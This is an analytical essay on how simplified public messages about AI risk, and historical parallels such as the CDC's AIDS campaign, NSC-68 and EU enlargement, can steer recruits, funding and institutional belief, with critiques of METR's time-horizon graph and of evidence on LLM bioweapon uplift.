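Both the scenario and its updates relied on a graph that METR published in March 2025. It plots AI models by release date and by their "time horizon". In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. The length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the AI takes. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI models try the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

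p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For example, if a model's horizon is four hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The graph then spread far beyond the people who had read the paper. Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of the METR paper, wrote in January 2026 that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. Kwa corrected several misreadings:

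- A four-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work alone for four hours. It means the AI can do tasks that take a person about four hours, half the time, and it usually finishes them much faster.
- The numbers are imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
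- A horizon for software does not apply to other work. For tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.
- People can't simply hand over every task below the horizon, because some tasks are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.
- Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can automate. The AI may need help half as often, but each failure may be more complicated to fix.

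Kwa still stood by the main result, which was the long-run doubling rate, and by an extrapolation that AI would reach a horizon of one working month in about 2030.

In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, each doubling of the horizon can come more easily than the last, and one setting controls how much more easily. Kwa also warned that plausible values for this setting could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data to choose between them. The graph's straight line is therefore much weaker evidence about the date than a reader might think.

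Nathan Witkin made a harsher criticism in Transformer. *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph relies on unreliable measurements of how long humans take to complete the tasks. METR found many of its testers through its employees' contacts and had only about three successful attempts per task. It also paid testers by the hour, which could have encouraged them to take longer, although it offered bonuses for speed. When METR compared testers with engineers who already knew the software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin also estimated that almost two-thirds of one main group of tasks carried some risk that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. He called the graph's popularity a sign of how easily flawed research can win "even expert assent" when it appears rigorous and supports a story that people already accept.

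Some of this affects the individual numbers more than the trend. If METR's human times were all five times too long, every horizon would be five times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, AI would reach any given horizon about 16 months later than the graph suggests. Witkin answers that the errors probably differ between tasks. If knowledgeable engineers would save more time on long tasks than on short ones, the true line would be less steep.

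Two reanalyses published in autumn 2026 tested parts of this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by only 14%, although Witkin had expected the uncertainty to be enormous. Systematic errors mattered more, since horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were faster or slower than typical experts by as much as people usually differ from one another. The doubling time itself could be wrong if the harder tasks had gone to stronger testers, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

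*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined whether equal distances on the graph represent equal progress. It found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. This would make some past progress less impressive than it appeared, and later progress more impressive.

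METR has become more cautious about its own numbers. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR discussed a mistake whose correction had cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also warned that results were growing more sensitive to modelling choices as models solved most of the available tasks. By May, METR was telling readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its latest position is that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure", a phrase from the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

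According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The article notes that people have often misinterpreted the original graph, then reports that the graph showed time horizons doubling every four months. METR's original long-run figure was about seven months, and four is closer to the faster pace some forecasters inferred from later models. Horizons grow eightfold in a year at the faster rate and a little more than threefold at the slower one.

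Critics can lose caveats too. The title of Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, fits a common use of METR's graph better than the graph itself. Naam compared projections based on the graph with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the gap was more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence against reading the graph as a measure of everyday research work. But METR had always said that its tasks were tidier than real work, and Naam compared the companies' data with an extrapolation from another index of AI ability, not with horizons that METR had measured.

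It is harder to find specialists who were misled. As evidence that experts agree with the graph, Witkin cites experts and AI publications that share and praise it, and a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. That shows influence, but people can knowingly rely on a flawed measure. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did so in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already measured one of about 12 hours, and Cotra decided the prediction was much too low. But Cotra also wrote that the 12 hours should not be taken literally, and gave the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

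The AI Futures Project has also been open about the graph's problems. In April 2026 it called the graph flawed but the best single piece of evidence for when AI will automate programming. In August it said that forecasting from the graph had "huge weaknesses", and gave most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. These forecasters may have trusted the graph too much in the spring, but they knew its main limitations and looked for better evidence.

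Safety researchers who don't specialise in measuring AI progress are more likely to have been misled by METR's time-horizon graph, such as an interpretability researcher who needs one sentence about AI progress for a paper's introduction. A direct test would be to collect technical papers that cite METR's work and count how many wrongly describe the horizon as the time an AI can work on its own. If this mistake became more common after the graph spread through the news and social media, and was rarer among people who had worked with METR's data, that would be fairly good evidence that the popular version had influenced researchers' own beliefs.

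## How public messages steer recruits and money

A public message can change a field without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose 400 people work on AI safety, and 30% of them think the most important danger is terrorists misusing AI. The field's campaigners mostly talk about terrorists, because officials understand that danger best. Over three years 700 more people join, and 60% of them put misuse first. The share of the whole field that puts misuse first is now:

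(0.30 × 400 + 0.60 × 700) / 1,100 = 540/1,100, or 49%.

The headcounts roughly match estimates of the field's size in 2022 and 2025, but the percentages are only for illustration. The average shifts by the newcomers' share of the field multiplied by the difference between their average and that of the people already there. Here that is 700/1,100 of 30 points, or about 19 points. The same 700 people would shift the average in a field of 20,000 by only about one point, so newcomers change the average much more in a small field that is growing quickly.

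Grants can have a similar effect on people already in the field, because some will switch to whatever funders are paying for. If those who refuse can't get grants and leave, the field's average opinion shifts too. These shifts count as feedback if the public message caused them. They may last, because newcomers eventually hire people, review grant applications and write public messages themselves.

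### The American AIDS campaign

The clearest example of money following a message comes from public health. In October 1987 the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) began telling Americans that anyone could get AIDS. Amanda Bennett and Anita Sharpe reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 1996, as part of Pulitzer-winning coverage, that CDC officials already had a fairly clear picture of who was in danger when they chose that message. A major study, then almost complete, put the average risk of infection from a single heterosexual encounter without a condom at one in five million if the partner was outside the high-risk groups. The risk was as high as one in 50 for anal sex with an infected partner or an injection with a contaminated needle.

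These two figures measure slightly different things. The second applies only when the virus is present, while the first also reflects how few people outside the high-risk groups carried it, a fact the slogan left out.

The officials had first tried a more direct approach. Walter Dowdle, a virologist who had helped create the CDC's AIDS office, wanted to warn the high-risk groups themselves. Television networks refused to show announcements recommending condoms, and a 1986 brochure that mentioned them never came out of White House review. In August 1987 an advertising executive ran focus groups in half a dozen cities and found that most people saw AIDS as somebody else's problem. The officials doubted that the public would pay for research and prevention if most heterosexuals thought their own families were safe. They also feared that people with AIDS would lose their jobs and homes. In a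 Gallup poll that year, 43% of Americans called the disease a punishment for moral decline, and a quarter thought employers should be able to fire people who had it.

The campaign's slogan came from a Baptist minister's son, who said on film, "If I can get AIDS, anyone can." The announcement didn't mention that he was gay. A brochure that the government sent to 117 million households in 1988 explained the dangers of anal sex and drug use, but it featured a woman with AIDS without saying that she had shared needles. The Wilson Quarterly's *Misreporting the AIDS Story* says the CDC chose to exaggerate the risk to heterosexuals. The slogan itself was true, and most of the exaggeration came from leaving things out.

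The CDC's prevention budget rose from $136 million in 1987 to $304 million in 1988, and reached $584 million in 1996. Bennett and Sharpe present the first increase as an apparent effect of the campaign, but the timing makes that doubtful. The US government's budget year starts in October, so if these figures are for budget years, the 1988 budget year began in the same month as the first advertisements. AIDS deaths were also rising, which gave Congress another reason to spend more.

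The evidence about where the money went is better. By 1996 gay men and people who injected drugs accounted for 83% of reported cases, but the federal prevention budget included nothing specifically for gay and bisexual men. Only 13% of the 2.4 million HIV tests carried out at government-funded sites in 1994 were for gay or bisexual men or drug users. A study of California's spending between 1989 and 1992 found that men who had sex with men made up 85% of cases, while programmes for them received 9% of the state's prevention money. Over the same period, the share spent on women rose from 13% to 29%, although the infection rate among women of childbearing age stayed below 0.1%.

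Much of this happened through the organisations that applied for grants. In a 1990 telephone survey of about 50 groups with CDC funding, fewer than 10% mentioned gay men among the people they served. In one three-year funding round, California received two proposals from low-risk groups for every one from a high-risk group. Many applicants wanted to educate college students. Wayne Sauseda, who ran the state's AIDS office, said it was hard to take money away from groups that already had grants.

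The money moved even though many of the experts didn't come to believe the slogan. Harold Jaffe, then the CDC's head of epidemiology, criticised it publicly and wanted help to go to the people who most needed it. The agency's unpublished research supported a similar conclusion. The message seems to have had more effect on the beliefs of people further from the research. Oregon's HIV programme manager said many community AIDS workers there were unwilling to acknowledge that the young people truly at risk were young gay men.

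The campaign's defenders had serious arguments. Helene Gayle, who led AIDS prevention at the CDC in 1996, said that people had been so frightened and confused at first that the agency needed to build basic understanding before it could be more specific. John Ward, who ran the branch that tracked the disease, saw little harm in a slight exaggeration if it persuaded someone to wear a condom. A former head of San Francisco's AIDS office recalled that money for AIDS was growing while government funding in general was falling. Even Don Des Jarlais, an addiction researcher who wanted a more candid approach, reported a real concern that Congress would cut the money rather than redirect it if most Americans learned their own risk was very low.

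Figures from James Kahn, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, allow a rough estimate of how much more money the general message had to raise than a targeted one to prevent as many infections. He calculated that spending $1 million on a high-risk population would prevent 150 infections over five years, compared with two or three in a low-risk population. If 9% of a budget goes to high-risk groups and the rest to low-risk ones, each million dollars prevents about 16 infections (0.09 × 150 + 0.91 × 2.5), so a general campaign has to raise more than nine times as much.

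This is probably too harsh on the CDC. The 9% figure covers California's programmes for gay and bisexual men but not those for drug users, and the calculation leaves out the campaign's effect in reducing discrimination. It also assumes that a targeted campaign could have gone ahead. Senator Jesse Helms and other politicians were blocking campaigns aimed at gay men, and if they would have stopped every such programme, the general message was better than nothing. This defence is more convincing for 1987 than for 1996, when the same pattern of spending had lasted for years. The criticism was not new by then. *Not Giving Credit Where It's Due*, in the Washington Examiner, responded to Bennett and Sharpe's article by complaining that some people had known all this at the time.

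Two epidemiologists later described something similar in the international response to AIDS. James Chin, who had produced HIV forecasts for the World Health Organization, argued in *The AIDS Pandemic* (2007) that international agencies had exaggerated the danger of epidemics in the general population outside Africa. In *The Wisdom of Whores* (2008), Elizabeth Pisani recalled working at UNAIDS, the United Nations' AIDS programme, where staff presented accurate figures as alarmingly as they could. They thought governments would not otherwise pay, because few politicians wanted to spend money on sex workers and drug users. The warning about the general population was right in southern and eastern Africa, where HIV did spread widely through heterosexual sex.

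### Arguments inside the nuclear freeze movement

Jaffe's protests did little to change the CDC's message, but in a looser movement everybody can join the argument over simplification. In the early 1980s, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, though many peace activists wanted far more. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) explains that Randall Forsberg, who proposed the freeze, wanted both countries to take part because most Americans would agree to that.

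In a 1993 study, the sociologist Robert Benford examined how disarmament groups in Austin, Texas argued about such choices. *Framing and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reports that some of the disputes were about reality, meaning what the problem was and what would solve it. Others were about how to present reality so that as many people as possible would join. Benford called the second kind "frame resonance disputes", which are about strategic simplification and can occur among people who may agree about the facts.

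Benford found that disagreements of both kinds were everywhere in the Austin movement and affected its organisation and how its groups got on. He concluded that the conflicts did some harm and some good. He also reported that when groups widened their message to attract new supporters, they had more internal fights over ideological purity, efficiency and turf.

The 2026 exchange between Rob Bensinger and Scott Alexander mixed the same two kinds of dispute, since much of what looked like spin was sincere disagreement. Such arguments probably protect the people who take part, because someone who has just argued over a slogan's wording is unlikely to mistake it for their whole view. They do less for people who join later and have heard only the slogan. Benford studied activists in one city, so the results can't show what ordinary supporters believed.

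The Texas Observer (1982) reported that David Edwards, who taught government at the University of Texas, wanted the nuclear freeze movement to start discussing what should come after a freeze. He feared that supporters would otherwise say "we took care of that" and turn to something else, although the United States and the Soviet Union would still have tens of thousands of warheads. A modest demand attracts people who want only that, so a movement that wins it could lose many of its members.

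This can't explain what happened to the freeze movement, which never won its demand. *Freezing out the public* (Entman and Rojecki, 1993) offers another explanation for the movement's limited success. It examines how the news media helped keep Americans quiet while their government pursued a policy most of them opposed.

The simple message also didn't last. In *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, Marullo compared surveys of American peace groups from 1988 and 1992 and found that the groups had moved away from two-country proposals like the nuclear freeze and towards cooperation among many countries. But the Soviet Union collapsed between the surveys, which gave the groups a strong reason to change that had nothing to do with recruitment.

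Funders can also help decide which message wins. Benford and Snow cite a 1996 study by Valocchi of why the American civil rights movement came to emphasise equal rights and integration. Valocchi found that this message won mainly because of who controlled the important sources of money, which organisation powerful politicians favoured, and which organisations they repressed, not because the public liked it best.

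### Earning to give

Effective altruism has had this problem several times. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, was an early promoter of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. In *Our mistakes*, the organisation recalls finding at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2014 that many people there saw it mainly as an advocate of earning to give. It had always thought that only a minority should do this, but earning to give was its most memorable idea and the press loved it.

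The Centre for Effective Altruism, which helps to run the movement, discussed the same episode in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. The full case for earning to give depends on questions such as who would otherwise take the job and what skills a person would gain from it. One supporter had written a 15-page philosophy paper about the idea, and another had written a 100-page master's thesis. Newspaper headlines reduced the case to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The people who gave the interviews had expected some distortion but hoped that reaching a much larger audience would be worth it.

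80,000 Hours thinks the message did the most harm by putting off people who would otherwise have been interested. This loss is hard to measure because people who never joined don't answer the movement's surveys. Someone who cared about effective charity but disliked banks would be missing from the results, and the people who did join would seem to have always agreed with one another.

80,000 Hours then pushed in the other direction, encouraging more people to work directly on important problems. Some readers took this too far as well. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, they concluded that earning to give was a bad choice for almost everyone, or that the movement had no use for more money. This overreaction was especially common among people who had never held the original misconception.

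The next message was that the movement was short of talent. *The career and the community* (2019) calls this very misleading, because it led talented people, especially recent graduates, to look for jobs in effective altruism that they could not get. Some became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours acknowledged adding to the confusion and decided to talk about shortages of specific skills, such as the ability to do excellent AI safety research.

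People also misunderstood 80,000 Hours' views on AI. In early 2020 a staff member informally asked several people who were very involved in effective altruism what they thought the organisation believed. They overestimated by a factor of two to five how much it valued careers in AI relative to other work on the long-term future, and by a factor of about two how much of the movement's labour it wanted to go into AI. The organisation decided against a post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because an earlier post about earning to give had overcorrected. Instead it featured other careers more prominently and broadcast a podcast interview that questioned the movement's focus on AI. By July 2022 it thought its recent articles had probably gone too far the other way and understated how important it considered AI risk.

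The Centre for Effective Altruism became wary of the mass media and preferred conferences and long conversations, where people can ask questions. In *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a campaigner who had advised politicians on social media agreed that the movement should protect the detail of its ideas, but saw no reason for it to stay off social media. Avoiding the public also affects who joins, since a movement that spreads mostly through personal conversations will tend to attract its members' friends.

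Recruits don't necessarily keep the priorities that first attracted them. *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity*, an academic critique, describes a divide between the movement's public image and its core, and a "funnel model" of recruitment. If the funnel works, someone who joins to fight global poverty may end up working on AI. In that case, the public message affects who joins, but newcomers' eventual beliefs depend more on the people they meet inside the movement.

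Organisations can also easily overestimate how many recruits their messages bring in. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, followed up with some of the people behind the most important career changes that 80,000 Hours had claimed credit for, asking in more detail what they would have done without the organisation's help. Some gave it a much smaller role than it had given itself. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. The organisation concluded that it had been too optimistic, especially about people who already had ties to effective altruism and might well have changed careers anyway.

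Such a correction can be large. In the opening example, suppose half of the 700 newcomers would have joined anyway, with the same opinions. Without the message, the share of the field that put misuse first would still have risen from 30% to 44% (330 of 750 people), so the message would have caused only five points of the 19-point shift.

### Biological misuse of AI

Officials can easily grasp the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. They already have agencies and budgets for this threat, and they don't have to imagine a machine with aims of its own. In surveys, some safety researchers even consider how well politicians understand a threat. If public messages steer the field, biological misuse is a likely area to have received more attention and money than the evidence justified.

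The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argued in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) that this had happened. 1a3orn examined a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release in a form that anyone could download and modify. One reason it gave was that they could help with biological weapons. 1a3orn followed every citation on this point, looking for evidence that AI could tell people something they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and for evidence that a lack of such information was a serious obstacle for would-be attackers.

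1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic, which warned that AI might greatly increase the danger within two or three years but did not publish the supporting data. Several other sources cited the same experiment, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. The experiment had no control group using an ordinary search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added. 1a3orn's most serious complaint was that nobody doing research this way could have discovered that open models were safe.

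1a3orn also looked at who had paid for the work. Open Philanthropy had given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the experiment's authors worked. It had also given at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had cited the experiment in one of its reports. 1a3orn suggested that the funder may have been sincerely curious, but the studies turned out badly and policy writers then repeated the results too confidently. Alternatively, the funder may have wanted research just good enough for a footnote supporting a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie between the two.

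Some of the many commenters on *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that the policy paper did not recommend banning any existing model and stated in a footnote that existing models might not be too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this, but answered that the paper relied on studies of current models when it recommended what governments should do soon. One of the policy paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism of the biological studies' quality and of how strongly the paper had put its case.

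A SecureBio employee also accepted that none of the studies showed that current models increased the risk. But the employee said that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, and that outsiders can't understand the field without allowing for this. The employee admitted that a researcher could misinterpret secret evidence and never find out. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants new laws based on secret evidence should invite trusted critics to examine that evidence, and pay them for their time.

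The most relevant reply, about funding, came from someone who had spent a year and a half at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy. They could recall only one project that the funder had asked for. They added that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn approved of, which argued that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. They guessed that the choice of topic depended more on what AI safety researchers found exciting than on the funder's wishes. If so, a funder could give its grantees complete freedom and still pay for a one-sided set of studies, because the grantees already had similar interests when they arrived.

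A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, an EA Forum post about the critique, guessed that the perceived danger of LLM-assisted bioterrorism might be a significant reason Britain and the United States had begun to act on AI. If so, much policy rested on weak published evidence.

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a much better test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with AI models or with only the internet. About 5% of the people with AI completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, which was not a significant difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also provides little evidence about people with scientific training or the more capable models released since.

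Anthropic's judgements about those newer models are more worrying. The company has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

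The danger may also change as AI agents learn to use specialised biology software. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, who expects agents to run such software for people within a few years. Most of this software is openly available and has no safeguards. Transformer argues that the risk of terrorism depends on whom these tools help most.

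A small chance of an enormous disaster could justify a lot of attention even if AI gives most people little help. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly released models that can significantly help amateurs would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. It puts COVID-19 deaths at 30 million and says such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase about three times as large, or worse pandemics. The post rightly calls its estimate quite uncertain.

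### Whether attention followed the message or the evidence

In 2023, attention to biological misuse was ahead of the published evidence, but this does not prove that the public message was responsible. Effective altruists had funded pandemic work since well before ChatGPT, so the field already had biosecurity specialists who would naturally ask what AI meant for their subject. Open Philanthropy might have backed the same research even if officials had found bioweapons as hard to understand as misaligned AI.

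The forecast that prompted the attention has also held up better than the early experiments. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress there was a substantial risk that, within two or three years and without safeguards, AI would be able to supply all the missing steps in a biological attack. Models from the beginning of that period gave novices no significant help in the 2026 trial. By shortly after the period ended, Anthropic was treating one of its models as a danger where known types of weapon were concerned. Because Anthropic is Amodei's own company, its judgement is weaker confirmation of his forecast than an outside trial with current models would be.

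In the AIDS campaign, officials had good evidence about who was at risk, and much of the money still went elsewhere. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2023 that biological misuse of AI was a minor danger, and it looks more serious now than it did then. The message about bioweapons might still have drawn people and grants away from work on losing control of AI. A funder could check this by counting its applications on each danger before and after politicians took up bioweapons, and by asking applicants in confidence which danger worried them most. California made a similar check on its AIDS grants by comparing the number of proposals from low-risk and high-risk groups.

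## Public arguments that bind those who made them

Suppose an AI policy organisation has spent five years warning legislators about terrorists who misuse AI. Its director then sees good evidence that losing control of AI is the bigger danger, but the organisation keeps to its old message. Its staff may have come to believe that message so firmly that the new evidence doesn't change their minds, which political scientists call blowback. Or they may accept the evidence in private but find it too damaging to say so publicly, which is called rhetorical entrapment. Both cases look the same to outsiders, but diaries, internal memos and private conversations can help to distinguish them, because people who feel trapped usually tell somebody.

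### How empires came to believe their own arguments

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Snyder asks why great powers so often kept expanding after expansion had begun to make them less safe. His answer starts with groups that each want something expensive. In Germany before 1914, the navy and the steelmakers wanted battleships, while the big landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain. No group could get its way alone, so they supported one another's demands, a practice called logrolling. The battleships antagonised Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia, although hardly anyone in the coalition had set out to make enemies of both.

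The coalition also needed a justification that sounded better than its members' own interests. The idea that expansion makes a country safe could justify almost everything they wanted, and both the groups and the politicians who held the coalition together used it. Snyder writes that after enough repetition, many of the people who made the argument came to believe it, as did much of the public. Even leaders who didn't believe it could become trapped, because giving up expansion would have broken up their coalition and disappointed a public they had stirred up.

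People often confuse these two outcomes. *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about the theory, uses "blowback" to describe an elite trapped by its own rhetoric. But a trapped leader may still know the argument is wrong.

The people who believe an argument may also be different from those who invented it. In *Imperial Temptations* (2003), Snyder calls Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers "self-aware manipulators" but writes that the generation that formed the Nazi movement believed the nationalist ideology completely. David Manheim describes the same pattern in AI safety, where newcomers learn the public version while older members remember what it replaced.

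Snyder credits the term "blowback" to Stephen Van Evera. In *Militarism* (2001), Van Evera argues that military officers usually have no special wish for war but want large budgets, prestige and freedom from interference. To get these, they tell civilians that other countries are hostile and that force works. After repeating this long enough, they may come to believe it themselves and press for war.

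Van Evera's evidence is a rough count of which militaries were keener on war than their civilian governments. Most of those that were keener belonged to a few countries, including Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia before 1914 and Japan before 1941. These militaries had also been unusually active in shaping civilian opinion. The record elsewhere was mixed, since Israeli officers were more eager for war than civilians in 1956 and 1967, but Hitler's generals were more cautious than Hitler.

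Blowback would produce this pattern, but officers who already favoured war would also have had more reason to campaign for it. Van Evera says only that these militaries "may well have imbibed" their own message, and that nobody has surveyed the question worldwide. To show that officers came to believe the message after they began promoting it, historians would need evidence of what those same officers thought beforehand.

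### Why institutions keep false ideas

*Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (Van Evera, 2002) explains why false arguments can take so long to run into contrary evidence. It builds on political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's argument that organisations tend to attack their own evaluators. An honest evaluation threatens the jobs and status of existing members, while those who would benefit from a change may not have joined yet. Before the First World War, for example, Admiral Tirpitz silenced German naval officers who questioned his strategy.

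Leaders may also avoid commissioning a study because it could leak. Opponents could use an analysis that found a fixable problem in a policy to argue that the whole policy was hopeless. So leaders leave the planning to loyal supporters, who are least likely to notice the problem. Snyder describes a more direct method in imperial Japan, where officials thanked and then fired the experts on a civilian planning board that had pointed out contradictions in the militarists' ideas.

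Failing to evaluate can prolong both blowback and entrapment, because believers never see the contrary evidence and trapped leaders can keep it from everyone else. Some critics still succeed, such as George Marshall, who criticised his superiors several times and rose to the top of the US Army. But Van Evera thinks it more telling that Marshall's colleagues had expected him to lose his job.

Van Evera thinks competition forces most private firms to do at least some honest evaluation. An AI company soon finds out if its model writes bad code, because customers leave. But customers won't tell it whether its claims about extinction or China are right, so competition probably does much less to correct them.

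### NSC-68 and "clearer than truth"

A well-known admission of strategic simplification by a senior official comes from the early Cold War. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. In April, a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department finished its report, NSC-68, which called for a rapid military build-up. The report remained secret until 1975, so its first audience was the government. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that its purpose had been to "bludgeon the mass mind" of top officials into a decision.

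Acheson also gave speeches around the country to win support for the same policy. In his 1969 memoir, *Present at the Creation*, he guessed that the average American spent at most ten minutes a day on foreign affairs. If officials had made their points "clearer than truth", he wrote, they were no different from most other educators.

Nitze's group had left out or flattened several disputes:

- **Soviet aims.** The group described a Soviet plan to dominate the world. Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, objected that its rulers cared most about staying in power at home.
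- **Which places mattered.** George Kennan, who had held Nitze's job before him, wanted to concentrate on a few industrial regions. Nitze's group wrote that a defeat for free institutions anywhere was a defeat everywhere.
- **The economic balance.** Willard Thorp, the department's senior economic official, doubted that the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States.
- **The price.** Nitze expected the build-up to cost about $40 billion a year, roughly three times the existing military budget, but the report gave no figure.

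Historians disagree about how much difference NSC-68 made. John Lewis Gaddis argues that it turned a selective policy into a commitment to resist communism almost everywhere. Melvyn Leffler thinks its aims were already established, and that the main change was how much money Nitze's group wanted. Truman approved the programme in September 1950, three months after North Korea invaded the South, and military spending roughly tripled by 1953. Robert Jervis attributes this mostly to the Korean War. The report did not bind the next government to its budgets. President Eisenhower cut spending, though it stayed far above its 1950 level.

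It is also doubtful that repeating the argument changed the minds of the people making it, because they may have believed it from the start. Acheson admitted that he had simplified the danger, but not that he had invented it. In February 1950, two months before his group finished, Nitze wrote in an internal paper that recent Soviet moves showed a boldness bordering on recklessness. He was still warning about Soviet strength in the 1970s. That could be blowback, but a simpler explanation is that he sincerely believed it early on.

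American policy towards China provides better evidence of entrapment. In March 1947 Truman asked Congress for money for Greece and Turkey, saying that the United States must support free peoples who were resisting subjugation. Supporters of Chiang Kai-shek, who was losing a civil war to the Chinese communists, asked why this did not apply to him. The administration privately thought his position close to hopeless, but it accepted an aid programme for him in 1948, partly to get Congress to pay for Europe's recovery. Thomas Christensen argues in *Useful Adversaries* (1996) that the need to keep public support for the wider Cold War effort made it hard for Truman to abandon Chiang, and that this contributed to the later fighting between China and the United States in Korea. The administration's public argument could constrain its officials without changing their minds about Chiang.

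### Trapped without believing

Frank Schimmelfennig gave the standard account of rhetorical entrapment in *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of the European Union's eastward expansion. For decades, western European governments had described their community as open to all European democracies. After communism collapsed, Poland, Hungary and other countries asked to join. Some members expected to lose from expansion, since the applicants were poor and would compete for farm subsidies and regional aid. These members had enough bargaining power to offer the applicants trade agreements instead of membership.

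Supporters of expansion then reminded them of the community's promises. Opponents couldn't reject the applicants on principle without suggesting that those promises had never been sincere. In 1993 the members agreed that eastern European countries could join once they met certain conditions, and eight joined in 2004. The reluctant governments apparently still had the same interests, because they kept bargaining over the details. The new members had to wait years for full farm payments, and most existing members temporarily restricted the entry of workers from the new ones.

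Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argue that long-term economic and political interests can explain the expansion without shaming. If Schimmelfennig is right, though, entrapment requires an audience that remembers the promise, and the person who made it must care what that audience thinks. It also works best when the promise has no respectable exception.

### The argument about China

The argument that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI is a good place to look for both effects. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, presented this argument to Congress and the president in 2021. AI companies make it too. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic cited the same rivalry when it asked for tighter controls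 on chip exports. The argument can support different policies, much like the German coalition's argument about security.

If the message had changed what safety staff believe, they should have come to think that slowing down was impossible. Some public statements sound like this. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. But this narrower claim applies to any company with competitors, and it would make sense even if every competitor were American.

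The best evidence against blowback is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They accepted that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They would have had little reason to ask for this if they thought slowing down was impossible.

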